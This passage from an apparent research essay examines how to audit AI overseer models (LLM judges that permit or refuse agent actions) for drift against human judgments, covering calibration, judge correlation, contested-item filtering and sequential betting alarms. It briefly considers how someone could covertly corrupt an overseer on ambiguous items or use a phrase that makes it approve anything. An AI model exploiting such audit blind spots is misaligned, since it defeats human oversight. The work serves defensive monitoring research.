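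Even the models' stated proportions were inaccurate on contested items. Ni and colleagues selected items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. Guessing 50% for every such item would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points, but the models' average error was 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and the prompt. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told that all these items were contested, but an auditor would want them to identify contested items.

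A newer model seems to have the same problem. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked GPT-5.6-terra to predict how 100 people had answered each of 3,113 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the prediction put about 23% of the answers in the wrong category. Two random halves of the human answers differed by only 8%, so sampling error explains little of the gap. The model's stated confidence averaged 90 out of 100 and was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

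Lail distinguishes uncertainty due to human disagreement from uncertainty due to a model's ignorance of how people split, which is why an auditor shouldn't treat every uncertain prediction alike. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split has made no error, and more human answers won't remove the split. More answers will help when the model can't tell a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one. Lail used a statistical model to select a tenth of the items for one more human label each. Choosing the items by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well and is much easier.

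### What reasoning does to the spread

Written reasoning makes an LLM judge's verdicts look more certain. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how widely a judge spreads its probability over the possible scores, with and without writing an explanation first. When GPT-4o scored one response at a time on the RewardBench dataset, writing an explanation reduced the standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. The spread narrowed in all 12 combinations of two models, three formats and two datasets. In 30 of 40 comparisons, the judges' average scores identified the better answer more often without the explanation.

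Once an overseer has written an explanation, its verdict probabilities reflect only that line of argument. A different explanation might have led to a different verdict. An auditor who reads the probabilities after a single explanation will therefore underestimate how much the overseer's verdicts could vary between runs, at least if its reasoning varies too.

Reasoning can help a model describe a disagreement while making its own verdict more one-sided. Ni and colleagues found that asking conventional models to reason step by step improved their predictions of human splits in 70% of comparisons on contested items. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but they asked for a verdict, whereas Ni and colleagues asked the models to consider why people might disagree and then state a proportion.

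The kind of training also matters. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, beat their conventional counterparts in only 9 of 50 comparisons on contested items, and longer reasoning rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read a sample of 40 cases. In 34 of them, the reasoning models focused on the guidelines without allowing for differences in how people would apply them, while the conventional models took people's different backgrounds into account. A focus on the guidelines is usually desirable in an overseer that applies written rules, but it becomes a problem if the auditor also relies on the overseer to identify where people would disagree.

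### Steady verdicts can still be biased

Across the four judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the share of verdicts that changed between identical runs ranged from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 9.7%, even at temperature zero. If variation between runs reflected human disagreement, these rates would be similar for different judges on the same material.

Instability is also concentrated in a minority of items. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models choose between similarly good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices went against its own majority, but on the median question the share was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Both judges exceeded 20% on eight questions. Answer order varied between runs, which may have affected these figures. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching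 the majority of all 50. Such a vote makes an overseer more consistent but moves it further from reproducing a split in human views.

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports on about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature zero. The 16 judges tested for consistency had an average test–retest reliability of 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one. The most consistent, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 on the easier benchmark but had the worst position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from that rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a reliability of 0.988, was 12.5 points away.

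Rerunning the same prompt cannot reveal a bias that is the same in every run, so the auditor has to change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order in which a permit-or-refuse overseer's instructions list the two answers. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, so their figures may not apply to an overseer that reasons before deciding.

### Removing the starting mismatch

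A constant mismatch is not drift, however large. The steady overseer is 40 points from the human split both on the day of the snapshot and a year later. An alarm set to go off whenever the distance exceeds 20 points would go off at every audit, even though the overseer never changes.

The solution is to measure the mismatch at the start and subtract it from later measurements. Let p be the share of people who permit an item, q₀ the share of runs in which the overseer permitted it at the snapshot, and q₁ the share now. The change in mismatch is

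(q₁ − p) − (q₀ − p) = q₁ − q₀.

Subtracting one signed gap from the other cancels out the human share and any error in it, provided that the auditor uses the same stored answers both times. In the earlier example of a rise from 60% to 70%, sampling error in the baseline hid seven of the ten points, but this subtraction gives the full ten.

The auditor must subtract before removing the minus signs. Here are three possible histories for an item that 60% of people would permit:

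| Overseer's permit share, then and now | Gap from people, then and now | Change in signed gap | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% → 100% | +40 → +40 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% → 70% | +40 → +10 | −30 | −30 |
| 80% → 40% | +20 → −20 | −40 | 0 |

In the last row, the overseer permits the action half as often as before, but its distance from the human split is unchanged. In the middle row, the overseer has drifted closer to the human split because it now refuses, in 30% of runs, an action it always used to permit. For an overseer that makes decisions, that is probably a change for the worse.

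Subtraction doesn't remove the noise from the overseer's own runs. With ten runs at each date, a change from 60% to 70% has a standard error of 21 percentage points on one item, but only 1.5 points when averaged over 200 such items. Subtraction also can't show greater leniency on an item that the overseer already permits in every run.

The auditor should subtract each item's own mismatch rather than an average. Inoshita and colleagues tried subtracting a model's average bias for each emotion. This reduced the divergence for three models, for example from 0.584 to 0.518 for Llama 3.1 8B, but increased it for Qwen3-8B from 0.453 to 0.487. An average correction helps only if the bias is similar from item to item. The auditor doesn't need to assume this in a drift audit, because the items stay the same.

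A constant mismatch can still be a serious fault. Luo and Gao's panel did no better than guessing, but an auditor who subtracted its starting error would have seen no problem. Auditors should therefore report the starting mismatch alongside the drift.

### Why a panel of AI judges can't replace people

Treating the votes of several different models as the label distribution avoids the expense of collecting human answers, but it can hide human disagreement. On the 60–40 item, nine overseers that each give the most popular answer would all vote the same way, even though 40% of people object.

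Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven developers 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets, in which 100 people had labeled every item. An error meant a departure from the majority of those people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

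k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main dataset the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The results on the other two datasets were 2.4 and 2.5.

People also tend to depart from the majority on the same difficult items, so nine is not the right standard of comparison. When Kohli drew ten human answers per item, they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. By this measure, the AI panel contained about half as much independent information as a human panel of similar size.

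Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between companies and about 0.44 within them, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's effective votes to 1.9.

LLM judges can agree with one another as much as people do, yet agree less with people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people and five LLMs. For how natural the language was, the average correlation was 0.36 both between two people and between two LLMs, but 0.21 between an LLM and a person. For whether the answer met the requirements of the task, which is easier to verify, the correlation between an LLM and a person rose to 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two people.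 An auditor who checked only how much the models disagreed with one another could mistake their shared preferences for the range of human opinion.

Disagreement between models is still useful for finding contested items. In the political science tasks, the LLMs disagreed more on texts that also divided the human coders, and the paper recommends sending those texts to people first. Kohli found a weaker version of the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.30 between disagreement in the AI panel and disagreement among people. But an auditor who sends only the disputed items to people will miss the mistakes the models share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items of the main dataset, and the human majority gave a different answer on 29 of those. People should therefore also label a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

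## Should items that were contested when first labeled be left out?

Contested items should usually stay in the audit. An auditor has good reason to leave them out of the count of plain errors, but dropping them entirely would hide any drift that begins where people disagree. The filter is also imprecise, because a few judgments per item aren't enough to reliably distinguish contested items from clear ones.

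### The case for exclusion

The main benefit of leaving out contested items is fewer false alarms. Suppose the auditor of the invented 1,000 items stores the majority answer of three people. An overseer that always gives the answer most people would give still contradicts about 76 stored answers, about 70 of them on contested items. If the auditor keeps only the items on which all three people agreed, the contradictions fall to about 13.

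Real data probably contain many false alarms of this kind. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three AI judges with users who had each voted for one of two chatbot answers. All three judges contradicted the user's vote in 15.8% of comparisons, against an expected 3.5% if each judge had disagreed with users independently. The judges may share a bias, or some users may have preferred the answer that most readers would think worse, which would make every competent judge look wrong at once. The data can't separate these two explanations, but the shared contradictions were rarer when people had a clearer preference between the two chatbots, which fits the second.

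Leaving out contested items also removes some of the overseer's noise. In the main experiment of *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed between identical runs, but the rate was around 40% on items whose verdict changed at least once. Those items are borderline for the model, and they only partly overlap with the items people disagree on.

Leaving out contested items makes the remaining differences easier to act on. If an overseer permits something that all three labelers refused, an engineer can look for the cause, but when labelers split 60–40, it isn't obvious that anything needs fixing. The report is also simpler, because one error count can replace the distributions and their statistics.

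*Diverging Preferences* (2024) argues that tests using an LLM judge to compare chatbots should leave out contested items and keep only those with high agreement. On one dataset, the judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73%). When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favored the answer that complied in 68% of comparisons and the refusal in 18%. On such items, a chatbot with a cautious but defensible policy would lose points unfairly.

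That is a good argument for leaving out contested items when testing the chatbot. When auditing the overseer, the same finding is a reason to keep them, because the auditor wants to detect any lean towards compliance, which would not show on items where everyone agrees.

### What the filter keeps and discards

In the invented audit, 95% of people agree on a clear item and 60% on a contested one. Three people are therefore unanimous on a clear item with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.8575, and on a contested item with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. The table shows what the auditor keeps under this rule and two others.

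| Rule | Clear items kept | Contested items kept | Contested items kept with the minority answer | Clear items discarded | Contested items discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 686 | 56 | 13 | 114 | 144 |
| All five agree | 619 | 18 | 2 | 181 | 182 |
| At least four of five agree | 782 | 85 | 17 | 18 | 115 |

With three judgments per item, more than a quarter of the contested items stay in because all three judgments agree. About 23% of these (0.4³/0.28) are labeled with the minority answer. These 13 items are worse than ordinary contested ones because the record doesn't show that most people would disagree with the label.

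Requiring five unanimous judgments removes nearly all the contested items, but half of the discarded items are clear. A larger panel is more likely to include someone who makes a mistake or has an unusual view, so requiring unanimity discards more clear items as the panel grows. Accepting one dissenter in five saves most of the clear items but also lets in more contested ones.

Whether the waste matters depends on the purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used a filter that caught most ambiguous questions but also discarded some clear ones. The paper accepts this because losing clear questions only reduces coverage, while ambiguous ones could distort its estimate of how often models reason dishonestly. For the same reason, losing 114 of 800 clear items does little harm to a drift audit if the losses are spread evenly. Losing most of the contested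 items is harder to accept because the clear items can't replace them.

### Being contested depends partly on the question

Leaving out contested items assumes that being contested is a lasting property of an item. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having 33 people from a graduate computer science course label the same dataset in two formats. The dataset had 720 conversations, each with two possible chatbot responses. People rated each response from 1 to 5, and separately chose the better response and said how much better it was. The same two people judged each conversation in both formats, at different times and in a new order.

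An item counted as ambiguous if the two people's scores were at least three points apart. About 10% of items were ambiguous in the rating format and 13% in the comparison format, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. If the two kinds of disagreement were unrelated, the overlap would be about 0.11. Several small LLMs also labeled the data, and the items they disagreed on overlapped even less with the items people disagreed on (below 0.07). Very few items were ambiguous under every condition.

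Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. The low overlap doesn't fully establish this, because nobody judged the same format twice, so it is unclear how much the ambiguous set would have changed if the question had stayed the same. The change could be large with two new people per item. In the invented audit, two people disagree on about 172 items, and a second pair answering the same question would disagree on only about 53 of those. Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided that problem by using the same people twice, but momentary changes of mind could still account for part of the result.

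Either explanation counts against a permanent exclusion list. An item that split the first panel might not split the next one, or might not split any panel if the question were "is this action reversible?" instead of "should the agent do this?". *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a related circularity, in which researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. An auditor needs some other evidence, such as people's stated reasons, before concluding that a contested item has no right answer.

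### How filtering changes scores and rankings

Removing contested items raises agreement almost by definition. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the ambiguous items, weighted kappa between the two people rose from 0.48 to 0.70 for ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. They describe the filtered data as high quality, but they selected the items using the same answers they then used to measure agreement. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, which is a fairer test, hardly improved (kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.59).

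Leaving out contested items also raises the overseer's score. In the invented audit, the overseer agrees with one person on 88% of all 1,000 items, and with the stored answer on 98% of the items that pass the three-person filter. A manager who saw these figures in successive reports might think the overseer had improved.

Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, measured how annotator disagreement affects models' test scores. They used SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage, and MNLI, a language-inference dataset. They sorted each test set by annotator disagreement, split it into ten equal parts, and scored 125 models on each part of SQuAD and ten on each part of MNLI. Scores fell as disagreement rose. A model's score had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across the SQuAD parts and 7.7 across the MNLI parts, compared with about one point across random subsets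 of the same size.

The ranking of the models differed significantly from the usual one in nine of the ten parts of SQuAD, but in only one of ten for MNLI. The MNLI result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because a ranking of only ten models has less room to change. Both results overstate how much an ordinary filter would change a ranking, because a tenth of the data chosen for extreme agreement or disagreement is much less typical than the 74% of items that the filter keeps in the invented audit. The models are also several years old. Still, an auditor can't assume that two overseers would stay in the same order after filtering.

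Filtering can also change the subject matter. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 914 medical cases to test whether models can tell how urgently someone needs care. Physicians were split on 37% of the messages from a Reddit forum but on 17% of the conversations from HealthBench, an existing benchmark, so dropping the split cases would cut the forum's share of the test from 40% to 33%. Even on the clear cases, models did much worse on the forum messages than on the HealthBench conversations (average accuracy of 61% versus 79%), so the filter would remove more of the material that models do worse on.

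Something similar may happen with the work of stronger models. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), AI evaluators scored the output of 32 models and agreed less about the higher-scoring models (a correlation of −0.51). If people do the same, which the paper did not test, filtering by agreement would leave an anchor set that over-represents simple work by weaker agents.

An auditor could instead select items by another criterion, such as how well they distinguish one model from another. In *DualEval* (2026), the most informative 10% of items reproduced the full ranking of models with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. The paper suggests retiring the least informative items, which would save money on a leaderboard but be risky in a drift audit. An item that every current overseer gets right doesn't help rank them, but a wrong verdict on it next year would be a serious warning.

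### Where would drift begin?

Whether excluding contested items helps detect drift depends on which verdicts change. The next table compares two kinds of drift under each filter. In one, the overseer reverses its verdict on 40 clear items. In the other, it switches from refuse to permit on 40 contested items that 60% of people would refuse.

| Items in the audit | Changed verdicts visible if 40 clear items reverse | Changed verdicts visible if 40 contested items switch |
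|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Only those with three unanimous judgments | 34 | 11 |
| Only those with five unanimous judgments | 31 | 4 |

If the drift is on clear items, excluding contested ones makes it easier to see. Contradictions of the three-person majority would rise from 76 to about 116 without a filter, and from 13 to 47 with one. If the drift is on contested items, the filter hides most of it. Suppose that 2% of the overseer's verdicts also change at random between runs, equally often in each direction. On the items with five unanimous judgments, this noise typically changes the number of permits by three or four, as much as the drift does. On the full set, the noise changes it by four or five and the drift by 40. Some drift remains visible after filtering only because some contested items passed the filter, so a better filter would hide even more of it.

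Nobody appears to have tested which items a corrupted overseer first judges differently from people. One argument for keeping contested items is that a small shift in an overseer's threshold changes the verdicts closest to it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), rewording a judge's instructions changed 24 of 299 verdicts. The changes had no dominant direction, and the paper suggests they fell on ambiguous conversations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested changes that should not affect a verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers, and found that verdicts on the same prompts tended to flip in two different kinds of AI judge.

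Selection effects are also a reason to keep contested items in the audit. Developers notice and correct mistakes on clear items, so the remaining drift will tend to be on items where each verdict is defensible. Someone trying to corrupt an overseer without being caught would also have good reason to start with those items. The problem gets worse if the overseer's developers know that the audit covers only clear items, because the audit results then give them no reason to correct anything else.

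There are equally good arguments for clear items. An attacker who finds a phrase that makes an overseer approve anything will use it on actions that the overseer would otherwise refuse outright. A malfunction can also affect every kind of item, as with the newer Mistral model that gave 93% of research proposals the same score. Kaplan's experiments are the closest to direct evidence, because his undisputed test questions revealed the effects of harmful training. But he didn't include disputed questions, so we can't tell from his results whether the answers to those would have changed earlier.

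Whether to leave out contested items depends largely on whether the overseer scores near its threshold on the same items that divide people. For example, an overseer might score each action from 0 to 100 and permit those above 50, where the score is the percentage of people who would permit the action, plus an error with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the threshold drops from 50 to 40, the verdict changes on about 41 contested items and four clear ones. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the same drop changes the verdict on about 25 contested items and 35 clear ones. Clear items outnumber contested ones among these changes because there are four times as many clear items overall.

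The evidence suggests that models' uncertainty only loosely matches disagreement among people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that LLMs chose "unknown" more often on questions that divided three human annotators. However, Kohli found only a modest correlation (0.30) between disagreement among AI judges and disagreement among people, and the overlap in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data was tiny, though their models were small and are now old. An auditor should therefore expect drift on both contested and uncontested items and not rely on either kind alone.

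### Telling errors from real disagreement

A better filter would remove careless answers and keep real differences of opinion. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a statistical model that tries to do this using the raters' backgrounds. It assumes that each group of raters has its own correct answer to each item. A rater either gives the group's answer or, with a probability that varies from person to person, answers without regard to it. The model estimates the groups' answers and the raters' reliability together. Raters who often depart from their own group look careless, and consistent differences between groups look like real disagreement.

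In simulations with known answers, NUTMEG's estimates of reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one correct answer for everybody. NUTMEG needs enough answers from each group, however. Five answers per item recovered the smaller group's views with 92% accuracy when that group made up 30% of the raters, but even 15 per item did not reach that accuracy when it made up 10%.

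Ivey and colleagues trained models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, then checked how well the models predicted new raters' answers. NUTMEG's labels improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that disagreements about offensiveness, such as whether friendly swearing counts, came from individual differences rather than demographic ones.

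*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) supports that reading with a separate analysis of the same offensiveness ratings. No recorded characteristic of the raters had a clear effect alone. Age mattered only in combination with the text, as hateful words affected older raters' answers more. The patterns also varied a good deal between datasets. For an auditor, NUTMEG is most promising where the groups are known and relevant, such as security engineers and ordinary users. If the dissenters on a 60–40 item have nothing recorded in common, NUTMEG will tend to treat their views as carelessness.

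Other methods look for wrong labels without using information about raters. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of many models' answers to find items whose stored label is probably wrong, and 95% of the 200 items it ranked as most suspect did have wrong labels. This is an easy way to choose items for human review. Deleting the flagged items automatically would be a mistake in an audit of an overseer, because LLMs share errors and can all disagree with a correct label.

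### Alternatives to exclusion

**Weighting** keeps every item but counts the contested ones less. A natural weight is the majority's share minus the minority's, which is 0.9 for a clear item and 0.2 for a contested one. Comparing the overseer with one person at a time already has this effect. Weighting avoids a sharp cutoff, but the 200 contested items carry only about 5% of the total weight. The switch on 40 of them would count as eight contradictions, so weighting, like exclusion, largely misses changes on contested items. Weights calculated from a small panel's majority are also too high for contested items. With five judgments, they average 0.40 instead of 0.2.

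**Separate reporting** gives the auditor a short list of clear errors while keeping the contested items. Linzmayer and colleagues do this in AcuityBench, where five emergency physicians judged each of 667 cases and could choose either one level of urgency or two neighboring levels. The physicians agreed well on 450 cases (α = 0.86) and hardly at all on the other 217 (α = 0.04). AcuityBench measures accuracy on the first group, plus 247 cases that already had suitable labels. For the second group, it compares the model's answers with the spread of physicians' answers and tests whether replacing one physician with the model would change the panel's median.

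Contested cases need their own measures because ordinary ones don't work on them. An α of 0.04 is below the level at which a random judge began to pass the test by Omar and colleagues. Even the specialized measures separated the models poorly. Accuracy on clear cases ranged from 53% to 85%, while each of the 12 models changed the panel's median in 32% to 39% of the contested cases. A drift audit is easier because the auditor can count changes since the snapshot and check whether they go in one direction.

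Reporting contested items separately works even if they are sorted imperfectly. If three people judge each item in the invented audit, they disagree on 258 items, which include 29 of the 40 switches to "permit". Random changes to 2% of verdicts would typically change the number of permits in that group by only two or three.

More raters can help identify clear items that had one dissenter by chance. Suppose ten new people judge each of the 258 items, for a total of 2,580 judgments, and the auditor reclassifies an item as clear if at least eight of the ten agree. That returns about 113 of the 114 clear items to the clear group, along with 26 of the 144 contested ones. The auditor should use only the new answers for this decision, and should also have the new raters judge a random sample of the unanimous items, because the unanimous items include 56 contested ones.

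More answers won't settle a real disagreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the answers from both formats, α on the ambiguous items rose only to about zero, or chance agreement. In AcuityBench, a physician who reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases agreed with the panel's median on only six. Gruber and colleagues criticize relabeling methods because they treat all disagreement as error, and an auditor who keeps adding raters until a majority appears would make the same mistake.

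Rewriting the question is the best option when people disagree because the rules are unclear. In 23 selected cases in *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of people agreed 62% of the time on which answer was better overall, but 92% of the time when comparing particular attributes. An auditor might replace "should the agent delete this folder?" with questions about who made the folder and whether a backup exists. People can still disagree about how much each fact should matter, so someone has to write a rule that combines the facts.

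The number of possible answers also affects agreement. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, asked three lexicographers to choose the dictionary sense of words in context, on items that a panel of models had flagged as suspicious. The experts agreed only moderately (κ = 0.54), and merging very similar senses raised both their agreement and the models' accuracy. Merging "refuse" with "ask the user" would probably raise agreement in an overseer audit, but it would hide a difference that users care about. After any rewrite, people must judge the items again and the auditor must take a new snapshot, because the old answers were responses to a different question.

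### Why the rule must come first

Whichever option the auditor chooses, the rule for sorting items has to be set before anyone sees the overseer's results. Otherwise it is too easy to excuse an error by finding someone who agrees with it. Suppose an overseer reverses the verdict on 50 clear items, and 95% of people think it is wrong on each one. If its developer asks 20 more people about each item, at least one will side with the overseer on about 32 of the items, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The developer could then call those items contested and remove them.

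Rechecking only the items where the overseer contradicts the stored answer is misleading, even when everyone is honest. Suppose an auditor has one stored answer for each of 1,000 items, and the overseer contradicts 120 of them. The auditor asks three new people about only those 120 and drops any item on which they split. This removes about 63 items and raises measured agreement from 88% to 94%, but some of the 880 items that nobody rechecked are just as contested.

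In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), the first author marked 14 of 69 test cases as arguable before running any model, and later left the expected answers unchanged on the grounds that revising them would be data dredging. Marking cases first is safer because the models' performance cannot influence which ones are marked, though one person's doubts are a rough guide to what others would dispute.

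An auditor can set the rule in advance and still correct labels that are plainly wrong. Philippov and colleagues chose a two-out-of-three rule before their lexicographers' reviews, which changed 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items. They also published each reviewer's choices, so others can apply a different rule. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people reviewed items on which an AI judge had contradicted the stored label, with control items mixed in. The paper uses the corrected score to check how much label errors matter, not as a replacement for the original accuracy. An auditor who finds a bad label can likewise report the drift twice, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones.

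The written rule should state how many people judge each item, how much agreement makes an item clear, and what change in each group will trigger an investigation. If the auditor later wants a different rule, the new one should apply from the next audit, and the old one should run alongside it for at least one round.

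## When an overseer departs from the baseline, what has moved?

If the items and the stored human judgments stay the same, the gap between an overseer and its baseline can widen only if the overseer's verdicts change. The overseer may not have got worse, though, because people might now judge the same items differently too. To check whether they do, an auditor needs new human judgments of those items as well as the old ones.

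### Detecting a change in the judge

Li deals with a similar ambiguity. If a company uses an LLM judge to score its product's answers and the scores start to fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. In the main version of Li's system, a cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores about 30% of them, and an alarm goes off if quality seems to have dropped.

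To check the strong judge itself, Li adds an anchor set of 200 old answers that people have already scored. After every five new answers, the current judge rescores one anchor, chosen at random. The anchors never change, so a better or worse product can't affect their scores. The gap for one anchor is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the human agree, and a higher one means that the judge was more generous. The judge also scores all the anchors before monitoring starts, and the average of these first gaps, q₀, is the reference for the later ones.

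Li measures the evidence of a change with a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each rescore that the gap will be above q₀. The result multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(g − q₀),

where λ is the size of the bet and can depend only on earlier results. Suppose that q₀ and λ are both 0.5 and the judge is an overseer that permits or refuses. If it permits an action that the stored answer refuses, g is 1 and the stake grows by 25%. If it refuses an action that the stored answer permits, g is 0 and the stake shrinks by 25%. If the two agree, the stake stays the same. A second gambler bets in the opposite direction, to detect a stricter judge.

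As long as the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average q₀ and the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting stake. HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers and one of Li's two datasets, has five scoring criteria, so there are ten gamblers. The anchor alarm goes off when any of them reaches 100 times its starting stake. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, however often anyone checks.

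If the product alarm goes off, the team waits for a set number of items to see whether the anchor alarm follows before assigning a cause. If the anchor alarm follows in that time, or if it came first, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise the verdict is "system", meaning the product. When both the judge and the product have changed, the verdict is still meant to be "judge", because the team can't trust a product alarm that came from a changed judge.

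Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and ran each test 60 times. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor alarm went off in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, a set of summaries. Two of the HelpSteer2 alarms were probably false alarms from before the change, since Li gives a rate of 97% in a comparison that seems to leave those out. The median alarm on HelpSteer2 came about 500 items, or 100 rescored anchors, after the change. With only 50 anchors and one rescore per 20 items, the alarm detected the change in four of 60 runs on each dataset.

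The rule never attributed this change to the product, but that result was almost guaranteed, because the product alarm reacts only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones. A better test used the original judge with stricter instructions, which did set off the product alarm. With a waiting period of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 of 120 on TL;DR. With 300 items, these errors fell to 10 and 0.

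### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A more common way to monitor a judge is to run a z-test on its recent gaps to check whether their average differs from the original by more than chance would explain. A single test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. But teams often repeat the test whenever new data arrive, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li did this on streams where nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm on 75% of them for HelpSteer2 and 67% for TL;DR, compared with 3% for the betting method on both datasets.

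A more careful classical method, with a threshold set on separate drift-free data, raised few false alarms but detected the new Gemini version in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

The same problem affects slower audits. An auditor who runs an independent test at the 5% level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. If the auditor knows the number of audits in advance, dividing the 5% by 12 solves this. Betting is more useful when the auditor might check at any time.

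### What the human labels contribute

Li's alarm depends less on the human labels than it seems to, because the human scores cancel out on average, as they did in the earlier subtraction of the starting mismatch. This leaves the change in the judge's own average score. Good labels still make the gaps less noisy, so the alarm goes off sooner.

Li assumes that the labels remain a valid reference, and accepts that if the standard changes, disagreement is harder to interpret as judge drift. The alarm would still show that the judge has changed, because it compares the judge with its own earlier scores. But the labels could no longer show whether the judge had become worse. Li suggests having people relabel the anchors periodically, but leaves open how.

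Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. On HelpSteer2's correctness criterion, the new Gemini version gave a different score on 30% of items, yet the average moved by only 0.008. If the overseer in the invented audit reversed 50 clear items, half in each direction, the average gap wouldn't change.

A stored label distribution would help here. Each time the overseer rejudges an anchor, the auditor could draw a stored answer at random and check whether the new verdict contradicts it. The 50 reversals raise the contradiction rate from 12% to 16.5%, so repeated bets on contradictions would gradually make money. With the ideal bet size, the bettor's money would reach 20 times the initial stake, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, after about 340 anchors. The auditor could also compare a fresh panel's answers with the stored distribution.

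### How testing agencies check their graders

Schools and testing agencies faced this problem with human graders long before they used AI. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) explain in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that an agency that reuses a written question needs to know whether its graders have drifted since the first time. In trend scoring, the current graders rescore a selection of the old answers.

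The way the agency selects those answers can make standards seem to drift. Suppose reviewers once permitted 900 of 1,000 actions and refused 100. If they judged all 1,000 again by the same standards, they might reverse 3% of the permits and 27% of the refusals, which is 27 actions in each direction, so the totals would stay the same. But suppose an auditor selects 100 of the permits and all 100 refusals to have enough of both. About three permits become refusals and 27 refusals become permits, so the number of permits rises from 100 to about 124. In an ordinary paired t-test, this would be strong evidence that the reviewers had become more lenient (t = 4.6), even though their standards had not changed.

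Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) solve this in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* with second scores from the first occasion. In the example, a second reviewer at the time would have permitted 27% of the actions that the first reviewer refused. If today's reviewers also permit 27% of them, there is no sign of drift, but 40% would suggest that reviewers have become more lenient. The method makes this comparison separately for each original score and then combines the results.

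In a large simulation, the solution raised false alarms about 2% of the time or less on average, however the old answers were selected. The ordinary tests were reliable only when the selected answers had the same mix of scores as the original answers. The problem also arises when software rescores answers that people or older software scored first, which is similar to an overseer audit. The solution requires at least two independent judgments per item from the first round, so an auditor who stored only one verdict per item can't use it.

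Human graders drift, though the effect can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes research on essay graders who became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The estimated total effect on students' scores was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points.

### Comparing four sets of answers

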